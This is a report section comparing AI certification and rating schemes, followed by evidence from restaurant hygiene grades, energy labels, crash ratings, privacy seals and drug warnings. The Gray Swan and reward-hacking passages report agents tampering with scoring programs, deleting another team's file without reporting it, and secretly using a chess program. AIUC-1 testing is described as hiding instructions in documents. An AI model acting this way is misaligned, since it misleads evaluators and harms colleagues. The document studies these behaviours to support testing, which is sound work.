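The experiment in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the right measure. In each round, participants decided whether to do a task themselves, such as spotting a fake hotel review, or hand it to one of ten AI systems. The proportion of bad systems varied between groups. Each system had one score for accuracy and another for data quality, which represented how well it would handle new cases. Some participants saw no scores, some saw only accuracy, and one group, in a market with many bad systems, saw both.

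Without scores, people used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common, and they learned little from experience. Seeing the accuracy score helped them avoid bad systems and improved their results enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems in the market. However, they handed no more decisions to AI than before. Most studies of seals measure how much people delegate, and by that measure the score would have appeared to have no effect.

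The benefit of an incomplete label shrank when most systems were bad. A simple calculation shows one reason why. Suppose all the good systems score high on accuracy, and so do half the bad ones, whose faults lie elsewhere. If two systems in ten are bad, nine score high and eight of those are good, so a buyer who relies on the score has an 89 per cent chance of getting a good one. If eight in ten are bad, six score high and only two of those are good, so the chance falls to 33 per cent. Buyers therefore need to trust the label much less in the second market, even though it is just as accurate there. Erlei and colleagues found that participants also interpreted the score less well when bad systems were more common.

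Even participants who saw both scores, and so avoided the bad systems, handed only about 58 per cent of their decisions to systems that were right 90 per cent of the time. They earned around 20 per cent less on average than they would have by handing over every decision. Caution about risk may be one reason. The scores in this experiment were also true by design, so participants did not have to wonder whether a certifier was competent or honest. They were choosing a finished tool for one task, which is easier than choosing a part for a product.

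*Certified But Imperfect*, a research summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes another experiment, in which 644 people used either a reliable or an unreliable AI system, with or without a certificate, to identify bacterial infestations. Before use, people with a certified system trusted it more than the others did (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). After use, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability mattered most. People whose certified system performed badly felt more let down, which reduced their trust further.

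OwnYourAI also reports that the certificate helped people rely appropriately on an unreliable system, because they followed its correct advice more often. Appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice, which this measure doesn't capture, so a person who accepted all of the system's advice would score perfectly.

People in this experiment corrected their first impression because the unreliable system made errors often enough for them to notice. If a recogniser got only one drug name in several thousand wrong, a doctor would not see errors often enough to be warned by them, and could stay less vigilant for as long as the certificate lasted. A hazard warning is meant to prevent this, but neither Pfeuffer's traffic lights nor de Almeida and colleagues' seals included one, so we cannot tell from their results whether readers would act on it.

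OwnYourAI summarises interviews in which experts wanted certifiers of medical AI to assess the doctor and the system together. Researchers could also test the label by studying doctors as they use the system. They could give doctors notes written by an AI scribe, with a few wrong drug names planted in them. They could tell half the doctors that the scribe has a grade of A, show half of each group a specific warning about drug names, and count how many of the errors each group catches.

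## AI certificates and ratings already in use

Fieldguide makes AI agents (software that uses a language model to carry out tasks with some independence) for accounting and audit firms. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026), the company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and an AIUC-1 certificate. The ISO certificate covers how the company manages AI, and the SOC 2 report covers its general controls, such as those for security. Only AIUC-1 involves testing how the agents respond to attacks, and none of the three gives buyers a grade.

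### Certificates for organisations and finished systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI. It requires an organisation to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its systems and correct problems. The certifier reviews records and interviews staff. A certificate normally lasts three years, with annual checks. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard concerns the management system, not the behaviour of an agent.

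At a company that makes speech recognisers, for instance, an auditor might check that somebody investigates reports of wrong drug names. The company could pass even if its recogniser still got one drug name in ten wrong, as long as it had assessed that risk and followed its own procedure for dealing with it.

The market for these certificates is young. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an audit firm accredited the following May. The accounting firm Aprio followed in July 2026 (O'Bannon, 2026, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*). ISO writes the standard but leaves certification to firms like these. Its annual ISO Survey counts valid certificates to its management-system standards, using figures from certifiers and accreditation bodies.

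The Austrian scheme Trusted AI assesses individual AI systems. TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture between the University of Linz, a software research centre and the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA, developed it. APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), an announcement by TRUSTIFAI, lists performance, robustness, secure software development and data protection among the criteria. Assessors judge whether the system is good enough for a defined field of use, and TÜV AUSTRIA issues the certificate.

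The scheme's statistical tests use random samples from that field of use. Suppose a hospital group wants a speech recogniser for English consultations at its 40 clinics. A certifier could draw recordings at random from all 40, and the error rate on them would be a fair estimate of the rate the group's doctors will see. Ontario's two simulated consultations could not provide such an estimate. But the method is harder to apply to a component on general sale, because nobody can randomly sample the consultations of future buyers.

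Random samples also contain few unusual cases. If one drug name in 500 has a dangerous sound-alike, a sample of 4,000 names will contain about eight, too few to show how often the recogniser confuses them. To write a hazard warning, a certifier would need to test those names separately.

TRUSTIFAI's announcement mentions "numerous projects" but does not give the number of certificates, their period of validity or the failure rate. TRUSTIFAI also offers to help companies find gaps and prepare for certification by TÜV AUSTRIA, one of its owners. This help may improve a system, but it gives the certifier's group a stake in the applicant's success.

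### AIUC-1 for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 certification scheme for these agents in 2025. According to Zeltser, the scheme has more than 50 requirements covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. An outside auditor reviews documents and controls once a year. AIUC itself attacks the agent every three months, for example by hiding instructions in a document to see whether the agent obeys them. CPA Practice Advisor reports that certification involves thousands of such scenarios, based on real incidents.

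Quarterly testing is frequent for a certification, but a vendor that updates its agent every week will release about 13 versions between tests. Zeltser also notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

The vendor chooses which agent to submit, with which tools and data, and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent". Zeltser therefore tells buyers to check the exact agent, model versions and tools that the audit covered. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society. Two holders of the same certificate may have gone through different amounts of testing.

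Most failures stay out of public view. Sensiba, which audits vendors for the scheme, says testing identifies weaknesses, which the vendor fixes before certification. The auditor then sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Fixing weaknesses this way could make agents safer and may be the scheme's most useful feature. But a vendor that sees which attacks worked may block only those. Chadda and colleagues hid failing examples from developers because of this risk. A retest would need new attacks to show whether the general weakness remained.

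The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, lists holders in a public registry. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025), for example, covers a company that sells AI coaching for sales staff. KPMG, the accounting firm, has a certificate for its agentic system and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. Including Fieldguide and Alpharun, there are at least seven holders.

In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the accountants' professional body, joined the scheme. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners describe their joint offering as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2, in which an accountant examines a company's controls, with AIUC-1, which covers risks specific to agents that SOC 2 does not. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*,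 calls it a promising step but warns that customers might take findings with a narrow scope for a broad endorsement. Desai profits from such audits as the head of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved.

The AIUC-1 half has limited independence because AIUC writes the requirements, approves the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to rating agencies paid by the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The reply has some merit, but it applies only to harms that lead to insurance claims, and a doctor who never learns that an agent altered a patient's record will not make a claim.

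### Graded ratings of models

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs AI benchmarks, released AILuminate in December 2024. The test measures how often a language model gives an unacceptable answer to prompts that invite one, in 12 hazard categories such as violent crime, self-harm and poor specialist advice. MLCommons keeps 12,000 of the English prompts secret. Other AI models mark the answers. The grade depends mostly on a comparison with a fixed reference built from small, freely available models. The table below assumes, for illustration, that the reference gives 10 unacceptable answers per 1,000.

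| Grade | Rule in the first version | Unacceptable answers per 1,000 in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1 per cent | Fewer than 1 |
| Very good | Less than half the reference's rate | 1 to 5 |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference's rate | 5 to 15 |
| Fair | Up to three times the reference's rate | 15 to 30 |
| Poor | More than three times the reference's rate | More than 30 |

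A fixed reference works better than the rankings in Morik and colleagues' care labels because new competitors cannot lower existing grades. It also avoids claiming that any particular rate is safe. But the top grade requires more precision than an automated marker can easily provide. If the marker wrongly flagged one in 200 safe answers, a model that never failed would appear to fail 0.5 per cent of the time and miss the top grade.

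MLCommons graded about a dozen systems at launch, with results ranging from poor to very good. The grades are useful for choosing a model for public conversation, but much less so for the maker of a medical scribe, whose main worry is a wrong drug name in an otherwise inoffensive note.

The AI Energy Score, which Hugging Face, Salesforce and others launched in February 2025, rates models from one to five stars for energy efficiency. It measures the electricity that graphics processors use to answer 1,000 queries on the same type of hardware. The first leaderboards covered 166 models and ten tasks, including speech recognition. Developers of closed models can run the test themselves and submit the records.

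This scheme is the closest existing equivalent to an energy label for components, and energy use is simpler to measure than almost anything else a certifier might grade. The stars compare models on the same task, so a model can lose a star when more efficient models are released. The rating leaves out accuracy, so a five-star speech recogniser may get more drug names wrong than a two-star one, and a hospital would accept the higher electricity cost of the more accurate model.

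### Rankings that need no consent

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks and covers 78 model releases. Gray Swan writes the tests, keeps the items private, runs them on new releases and publishes every result. Developers do not have to apply, so they cannot hide a bad result by not applying, as they can under the voluntary schemes in Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model.

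One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals in New Gray Swan Safety Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file another team was using, without reporting it. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is run five times. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

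| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In 1,000 runs of this kind, the best model would cheat about 8 times and the worst about 628 times. Sampling error can't plausibly explain that gap. A buyer who plans to leave an agent unsupervised has good reason to avoid Gemini 3.8 Flash, or at least to test it carefully first. A certifier would also have good reason to put a hazard warning on it.

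The smaller gaps support much weaker conclusions. Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If Gemini 4 Neon's score is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.9 points or more about one time in ten. An authority that gave an A for rates up to 5 per cent and a B for rates up to 15 would give Opus 5.5 an A, but its true rate could easily fall in the B band.

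Even the large gap does not predict how often either agent will cheat at a buyer's own tasks. The average gives equal weight to 25 scenarios that Gray Swan chose, and a buyer may need only two of them, or none. Other tests produce very different rates. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on one set of programming tasks.

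The instructions also matter a great deal. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added a definition that limited "ability" to the model's own reasoning, it used the program in none of five attempts. Even with only five attempts, a difference this large is very unlikely to be chance. The result suggests that some apparent cheating comes from unclear instructions, and a label could include advice to buyers to state which tools are off limits.

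The score also depends on how much cheating the evaluator detects. NIST found cheating in its past test records using an automated tool and human review, but cautions that its figures reflect what the tool detected and are not absolute measures of any model's behavior. An agent that hid its shortcuts well could therefore score better than one that hid them poorly. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, so a certifier that grades an agent by completed tasks must also check how the agent completed them.

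A low cheating rate would be a poor substitute for an overall safety grade. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest cheating rates, but Google's newest Gemini models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in documents and web pages. A single letter grade for both properties would hide this difference, which matters because an agent that reads e-mail from strangers needs resistance to hidden instructions more than one that works only on a company's own files.

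A second, independently designed test would help show how far the ranking holds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that let them skip checks or alter the functions that score them.

Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, according to Faisal. It also sells private tests to AI developers, and is working on 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear on the tracker. Keeping test questions secret can also be difficult. To test a closed model, an outside group normally has to send its questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Dyff, the prototype evaluation authority, avoids this by running the model on the authority's computers.

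### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | What the testers examine | Who tests | Result | Duration | Number so far | Publication of poor results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Accredited certifiers | Certificate or none | Three years, with yearly checks | Collected through the annual ISO Survey | Generally none |
| Trusted AI | A system in a defined use | TÜV AUSTRIA | Certificate | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
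| AIUC-1 | A chosen agent and the controls around it | AIUC and an outside auditor | Certificate or none | Yearly audit, quarterly retests | At least seven holders | Registry of holders |
| AILuminate | A model's answers to hazardous prompts | MLCommons | Five grades | Tied to the version of the test | About a dozen at launch | Yes, low grades |
| AI Energy Score | Energy use on one task | Organisers, or developers of closed models | One to five stars | Until the organisers recalculate | 166 models at launch | Yes, low ratings |
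| Frontier Hazard Tracker | Behaviour on up to 17 benchmarks | Gray Swan | Percentages | Tied to a model release | 78 releases | Yes, every result |

Auditors for the certificates can read a company's internal records and question its staff, which no outside ranking can do. The ratings better distinguish one model from another, and they include bad results. This difference fits Harbaugh and Rasmusen's finding that voluntary schemes tend to avoid fine grades.

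The buyer of a name-recognition model needs a label with a grade for one task, a warning about known failures, and conditions of use. None of the six schemes issues such a label, but a certifier might be able to combine their methods by running the model on a random sample from a stated field of use, as in Trusted AI, grading the result against a fixed reference, as in AILuminate, and repeating the test every quarter, as in AIUC-1.

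### Effects on incidents, products and purchases

No well-known study shows that any of these schemes has reduced incidents. The certificates are new, and vendors who apply for them may have been more careful to begin with. Public incident data do not yet help much. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents and rates 121 as severe. Its totals are given by type and severity, but not by whether the agent had a certificate.

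Researchers would need to know how much people used each agent, in addition to that detail. Suppose a certified agent caused 30 incidents in 3 million tasks and an uncertified one caused 10 in 500,000. The certified agent would have three times as many reports but half the incident rate.

The evidence that certification improves products is slightly stronger, though still indirect. If vendors fix weaknesses before receiving an AIUC-1 certificate, as Sensiba describes, at least some agents probably improve. Nobody seems to have published how much they improve. AIUC could measure this by attacking each agent with new scenarios before and after the repairs, then publish the average change.

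Scores on the Frontier Hazard Tracker have improved between some versions, but the tracker did not cause this. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 per cent, but Anthropic released both models before the tracker launched. A fairer test of the tracker's influence would compare future progress on the properties that Gray Swan publishes with progress on similar properties that nobody ranks.

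There are signs of interest in AIUC-1 but no measured effect on purchases. Schellman reported more than 60 security leaders in the AIUC-1 consortium in an undated announcement, and KPMG has since reported more than 250. However, joining a consortium is much easier than rejecting an uncertified supplier. Zeltser suggests that demand from buyers would be the clearest reason for a vendor to seek the certificate, and expects its value to become clear only after several rounds of use and scrutiny.

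AIUC's insurance business could eventually provide better evidence than any of this, because claims cost money and somebody has to investigate them. If only certified agents can get cover, claims can't be used to compare them with uncertified ones. But claims could still show whether agents that did badly in the quarterly attacks later caused larger losses, and therefore whether the attacks measure the right things.

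## What graded labels have done for other products

Certificates for AI are too new for anyone to know whether they prevent harm. Some older labels have been in use for decades, long enough for researchers to study their effects on sales, product designs and injuries. Most are for shoppers rather than engineers and cover finished products rather than parts, but once a grade affects sales, makers and inspectors have similar reasons to respond to it in both cases.

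### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to have restaurants post their hygiene grades in the window. Since January 1998, a score of 90 or more out of 100 has earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets a card showing its score. Each city in the county could choose to make posting compulsory, and most did within a year.

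Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change with grade cards was that customers could see the result. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) compared inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions before and after the cards were introduced. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no effect on its revenue. Under compulsory posting, revenue rose by 5.7 per cent at restaurants with an A (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one), rose by 0.7 per cent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 per cent at those with a C.

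The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 between 1996 and 1998. Two changes to the scoring rules added roughly 10 points, and Jin and Leslie attributed only 4.4 points to compulsory cards. Even those points could have come from more generous inspectors, so they examined hospital admissions, which an inspector's generosity cannot affect. They found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 per cent compared with the rest of California, after allowing for admissions for other digestive illnesses.

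This finding became a standard argument for grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) counted nearly 30 jurisdictions that had adopted restaurant grading since the finding was published. Officials or commentators cited the finding in 61 per cent of the adoption debates the paper identified.

Ho and colleagues reproduced the result, then extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and added the cases of illness that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities. The longer record showed that a large salmonella outbreak, linked to contaminated eggs, had hit Southern California in the mid-1990s but had little effect in the north. Cases in Los Angeles were already falling when restaurant grading began there, and they fell in much the same way in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

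| Year | Los Angeles: salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Orange County: salmonella cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Next, Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, yet the method showed a drop of about a quarter in hospital admissions for food-borne illness, the same as for Los Angeles. The method also depended on the assumption that food-borne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption, the effect of the grades disappeared.

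In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion but conceded that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Salmonella fell by 46 per cent in Orange County between 1997 and 1999 and by 41 per cent in Los Angeles, so the grades would need to have had a remarkably large effect outside Los Angeles, and the end of the egg outbreak is a simpler explanation.

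The grades may still have prevented some illness. Los Angeles County had only about 213 hospital admissions for salmonella a year in the late 1990s, so a 20 per cent fall would have meant about 43 fewer, and a single outbreak can hide a change of that size. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader note in the working-paper version that sounder methods lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. A county of more than nine million people had too few cases to detect such effects reliably, so researchers will have great difficulty measuring whether a label on a speech recogniser prevents rare injuries.

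Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital data were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens, and inspectors' later behaviour gives reason to doubt that they did.

### Scores just inside the top grade

*Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) examined 140,163 Los Angeles inspections from 2014 to 2016. The most common score was 90, the lowest that earns an A. This alone does not show that inspectors inflated scores, since a restaurant might do just enough cleaning to get an A.

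To separate the two explanations, Makofske used eleven violations for which an inspector deducts either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. Suppose a restaurant has already lost 8 points and the inspector finds food at the wrong temperature. A deduction of 2 leaves it with 90 and an A, while a deduction of 4 leaves it with 88 and a B. Another restaurant that has lost only 4 points would get an A either way. This second restaurant is cleaner, so it should receive the smaller deduction at least as often. But restaurants whose grade was at stake were 28 to 40 per cent more likely to receive the smaller deduction.

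The pattern held for all eleven violations, including poor hand-washing, which takes almost no effort to avoid while an inspector is watching. Makofske estimated that inspectors had improved the grade in as many as 5,921 inspections, more than a quarter of those in which their choice could affect the grade.

In 2017, the county began to deduct 3 extra points from restaurants with more than one 4-point violation. Inspectors seem to have responded by becoming 46 per cent more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new rule could lower a restaurant's grade, according to *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?* (Makofske, 2025). The inspectors who responded most to grades were otherwise among the strictest. Some others often chose the smaller deduction regardless of the grade, so removing every inspector who bent scores near a grade boundary could leave a more lenient staff.

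New York introduced letter grades for restaurants in 2010. Inspectors give points for violations, so lower scores are better, and 13 is the highest score that earns an A. The urban planner Ben Wellington found about three times as many scores of 13 as of 14, according to the food-safety site barfblog. Restaurants can also appeal. Rothbart's study of 222,527 New York inspections from 2007 to 2014 found that appeals reduced violations more often when a grade was at stake, and that results depended heavily on how close the score was to a grade boundary.

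A more basic problem in New York was that inspectors disagreed. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) cites a city audit from before the letter grades. The audit found that some inspectors gave an average score of 15 and others 50, although the city supposedly assigned inspectors at random. A restaurant's grade could therefore depend more on who inspected it than on its kitchen. After the first year of grading, the health department reported that 38 per cent of restaurants with a B-level score had earned an A when inspected again. Ho replied that 39 per cent of all restaurants earned an A at the first inspection, so the apparent improvement could be pure chance.

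Ho's study covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grades gave customers almost no help in choosing. In New York, a good score predicted later cleanliness poorly, and restaurants without an A could post a "grade pending" card until a hearing. The city also had to move inspectors from the most dangerous kitchens to disputes over grades.

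When people mark a speech recogniser's errors, they must decide whether a wrong word in a medical note is serious or trivial, and sympathy for the maker could make them lenient, as it did the Los Angeles inspectors. Scoring by software avoids this risk, and an evaluation authority can reduce it for human markers by hiding the running total from them.

### Energy labels

The European Union has graded refrigerators from A to G since 1995. According to the European Commission, about two-thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A. The EU had added A+ and A++ above class A for refrigerators in 2004, and added A+++ under rules adopted in 2010. By 2017 more than 90 per cent of sales were in these three classes. The machines became much more efficient, but the label was only partly responsible, because the EU also banned the least efficient refrigerators in 1999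 and tightened the limits later.

The extra classes made the grades harder to interpret. From 2012, A+ was effectively the worst grade most new refrigerators could have. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012), in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco-labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*, asked German consumers to choose between televisions. Energy efficiency mattered less to them when the label used the extended scale than when it ran from A to G.

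In March 2021, the EU returned to an A to G scale for refrigerators, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions. It set the boundaries so that class A was almost empty. A refrigerator that had been A+++ might now be a C. EU law calls for new boundaries once 30 per cent of products sold are in class A, or half are in the top two classes. New boundaries leave room at the top for better products, but an unchanged refrigerator can lose two or three grades when they take effect. Machine-learning components improve much faster than refrigerators, so their labels would need to show which year's scale they use.

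In *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2018), Sébastien Houde found that some US refrigerator buyers valued ENERGY STAR's single mark well above the electricity a certified model would save them, others compared running costs, and a third group paid attention to neither. Houde also found, in *Bunching with the Stars*, that makers clustered their refrigerators at the programme's requirement and charged more for certified ones, as the theory of pass marks predicts.

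NTIA cites Energy Star's own estimate that the programme has prevented 4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions since 1992. Any such figure depends on a guess about what people would have bought without the label. Until 2011, it also depended largely on manufacturers' honesty. In *Energy Star Program* (2010), GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that its investigators set up four fake companies and applied for certification of 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, refused 2 and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

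The programme approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and listed a refrigerator on its website within a day. It also accepted a heat pump whose claimed efficiency was higher than that of any certified product. Two of the fake companies received enquiries from real firms that wanted to buy their products.

Only 4 of the 20 applications required an independent check. The check worked in two of these cases, where the programme had chosen the testing firm. In another, GAO's investigators got round it by stating that the product met a safety standard. GAO did not examine the tests that the programme and rival makers ran on products already in shops, so its results do not show how many real products failed to meet the programme's requirements.

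The agencies tightened the approval process after the investigation. Since 2011, makers have had to send test results from a recognised laboratory to an independent certifier, and certifiers retest a sample of products each year. In September 2026, the two agencies finalised a plan for the programme's transition (Freedman, 2026, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*).

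### Car crash ratings

Crash ratings have the best evidence that a higher grade means less harm. In *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (1994), Charles Kahane of the US road-safety agency NHTSA studied head-on crashes between two cars whose drivers both wore seat belts. After allowing for the cars' weights and the drivers' ages, he found that drivers of cars with good test scores were 20 to 25 per cent less likely to die than drivers of cars with poor scores.

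Careful drivers may buy safer cars, so a simple comparison of death rates could mislead. Kahane avoided much of this problem by comparing two drivers in the same collision, who faced the same road and weather. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) used a similar method on crashes in Sweden. The risk of death was 68 per cent lower (plus or minus 32 points) in five-star cars than in two-star cars. The risk of any injury was only about 10 per cent lower.

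NHTSA warns buyers to compare frontal crash ratings only between vehicles whose weights differ by no more than 250 pounds. Its frontal test crashes each vehicle into a fixed barrier, which is similar to a crash with another vehicle of the same weight. If a light car with five stars collides with a heavy truck with four, the car may protect its driver less well than the truck protects its own.

It is harder to establish whether the ratings caused makers to build safer cars, because laws on airbags and seat belts changed in the same years. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, unintentionally provided unusually clear evidence. In 2012 it introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of the car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Many of the first models tested did badly, and makers redesigned them.

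In 2016, IIHS crashed seven small sport-utility vehicles on the passenger's side, all of which had its top rating for the driver's-side test. Only one would have earned the top rating on the passenger's side. The passenger's side of a Toyota RAV4 crumpled inwards 13 inches further than the driver's side had, and the car would have received the lowest rating. IIHS could see from the structures of the RAV4 and a Nissan Rogue that the makers had built the two sides differently.

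Carmakers designed for the test by strengthening the driver's side more than the passenger's side. This difference is also good evidence that the test improved cars, since better steel or general engineering progress would have strengthened both sides. IIHS responded by adding the passenger's side to its ratings in 2017, and ten of the first 13 midsize cars it rated earned the top grade. A test of speech recognisers that covers only drug names could likewise lead makers to neglect doses, and the authority would have to test doses occasionally to find out whether they had.

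### Web privacy seals

A seal can attract the sites that visitors should avoid. In the 2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known organisation that certified websites for how they handled personal information. Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), using ratings from SiteAdvisor. This service downloaded programs from websites and gave each site a new e-mail address to see whether spam arrived. About 2.5 per cent of all sites were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 5.4 per cent of those certified by TRUSTe.

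The seal mainly required a site to publish a privacy policy and follow it, which a site that planned to send spam could still do. Such a site also had more to gain from the seal than a well-known shop, which didn't need one to reassure visitors. In the voluntary schemes that Harbaugh and Rasmusen modelled, sellers of poor products don't apply because the certifier would measure quality accurately. They lose this reason to stay away if the certifier rejects almost nobody. Edelman's result then requires only that bad sites be a little more than twice as likely as good ones to buy the seal.

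The ratings measured spam and unwanted software, which are not quite the same as the misuse of personal data that TRUSTe's certification covered. Edelman found that the difference remained when he compared only complex commercial sites, which suggests that it did not arise simply because certified businesses were more complex and had more opportunities for misconduct. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a stricter rival, were slightly more trustworthy than average, so the fault lay with TRUSTe's weak requirements and checks rather than with seals in general.

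The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped its yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public it did them. TRUSTe settled the case in 2014. A label for AI components based mostly on developers' documents could attract the same kind of applicant, especially among little-known developers.

### Hazard warnings

In 2004, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered a black-bordered warning, its most prominent kind, on antidepressant labels. It had combined the results of 24 trials involving about 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4 per cent of those who took the drugs and 2 per cent of those who took a placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide. In 2007, the FDA extended the warning to adults under 25.

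Researchers agree that antidepressant prescriptions fell after the FDA warnings, but disagree about what happened to patients. In *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior after FDA Warnings and Media Coverage*, Lu and colleagues (2014) used insurance records covering about 1.1 million adolescents and 1.4 million young adults. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was about 31 per cent lower than earlier trends predicted, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22 per cent higher. Deaths by suicide did not change. They concluded that untreated depression might have led to more suicide attempts.

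Barber, Azrael and Miller objected in *A False Alarm?* (2014) that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data showed no increase in self-harm among young people. News coverage also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the box. A 2024 review by Soumerai and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the disputed 2014 study, concluded that the warnings had done more harm than good. The dispute continues, but treatment also fell among adults over 24, whom the warnings did not cover, and that is hard to explain unless people read the warnings too broadly.

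An accurate hazard warning can still lead people to a worse alternative. The 2007 version of the boxed warning on antidepressants added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide. On the label of an AI medical scribe, a warning about wrong drug names should include instructions for checking them, because a doctor who stops using the scribe and writes notes from memory at the end of the day will also make mistakes.

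In California, warnings are so common that people stop noticing them. Since 1988, Proposition 65 has required businesses to warn people about exposure to chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 entries. A company that omits a required warning can face penalties of up to $2,500 a day for each violation, and private citizens can sue. Unnecessary warnings cost almost nothing, so companies put them on car parks, hotels and furniture. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee needed a warning because roasting produces acrylamide, and the state exempted coffee the next year.

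Few shoppers can learn much from a warning that appears almost everywhere, but California's law may still have reduced exposure to the chemicals it lists. Some makers removed those chemicals to avoid needing a warning. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures* (Knox et al., 2024) found that levels of several chemicals in Americans' blood and urine fell after California listed them, both inside and outside the state. Other regulations may have contributed to the decline. Makers also sometimes replaced a listed chemical with a closely related one. For example, levels of bisphenol A, used in plastics, fell while levels of its substitute, bisphenol S, rose.

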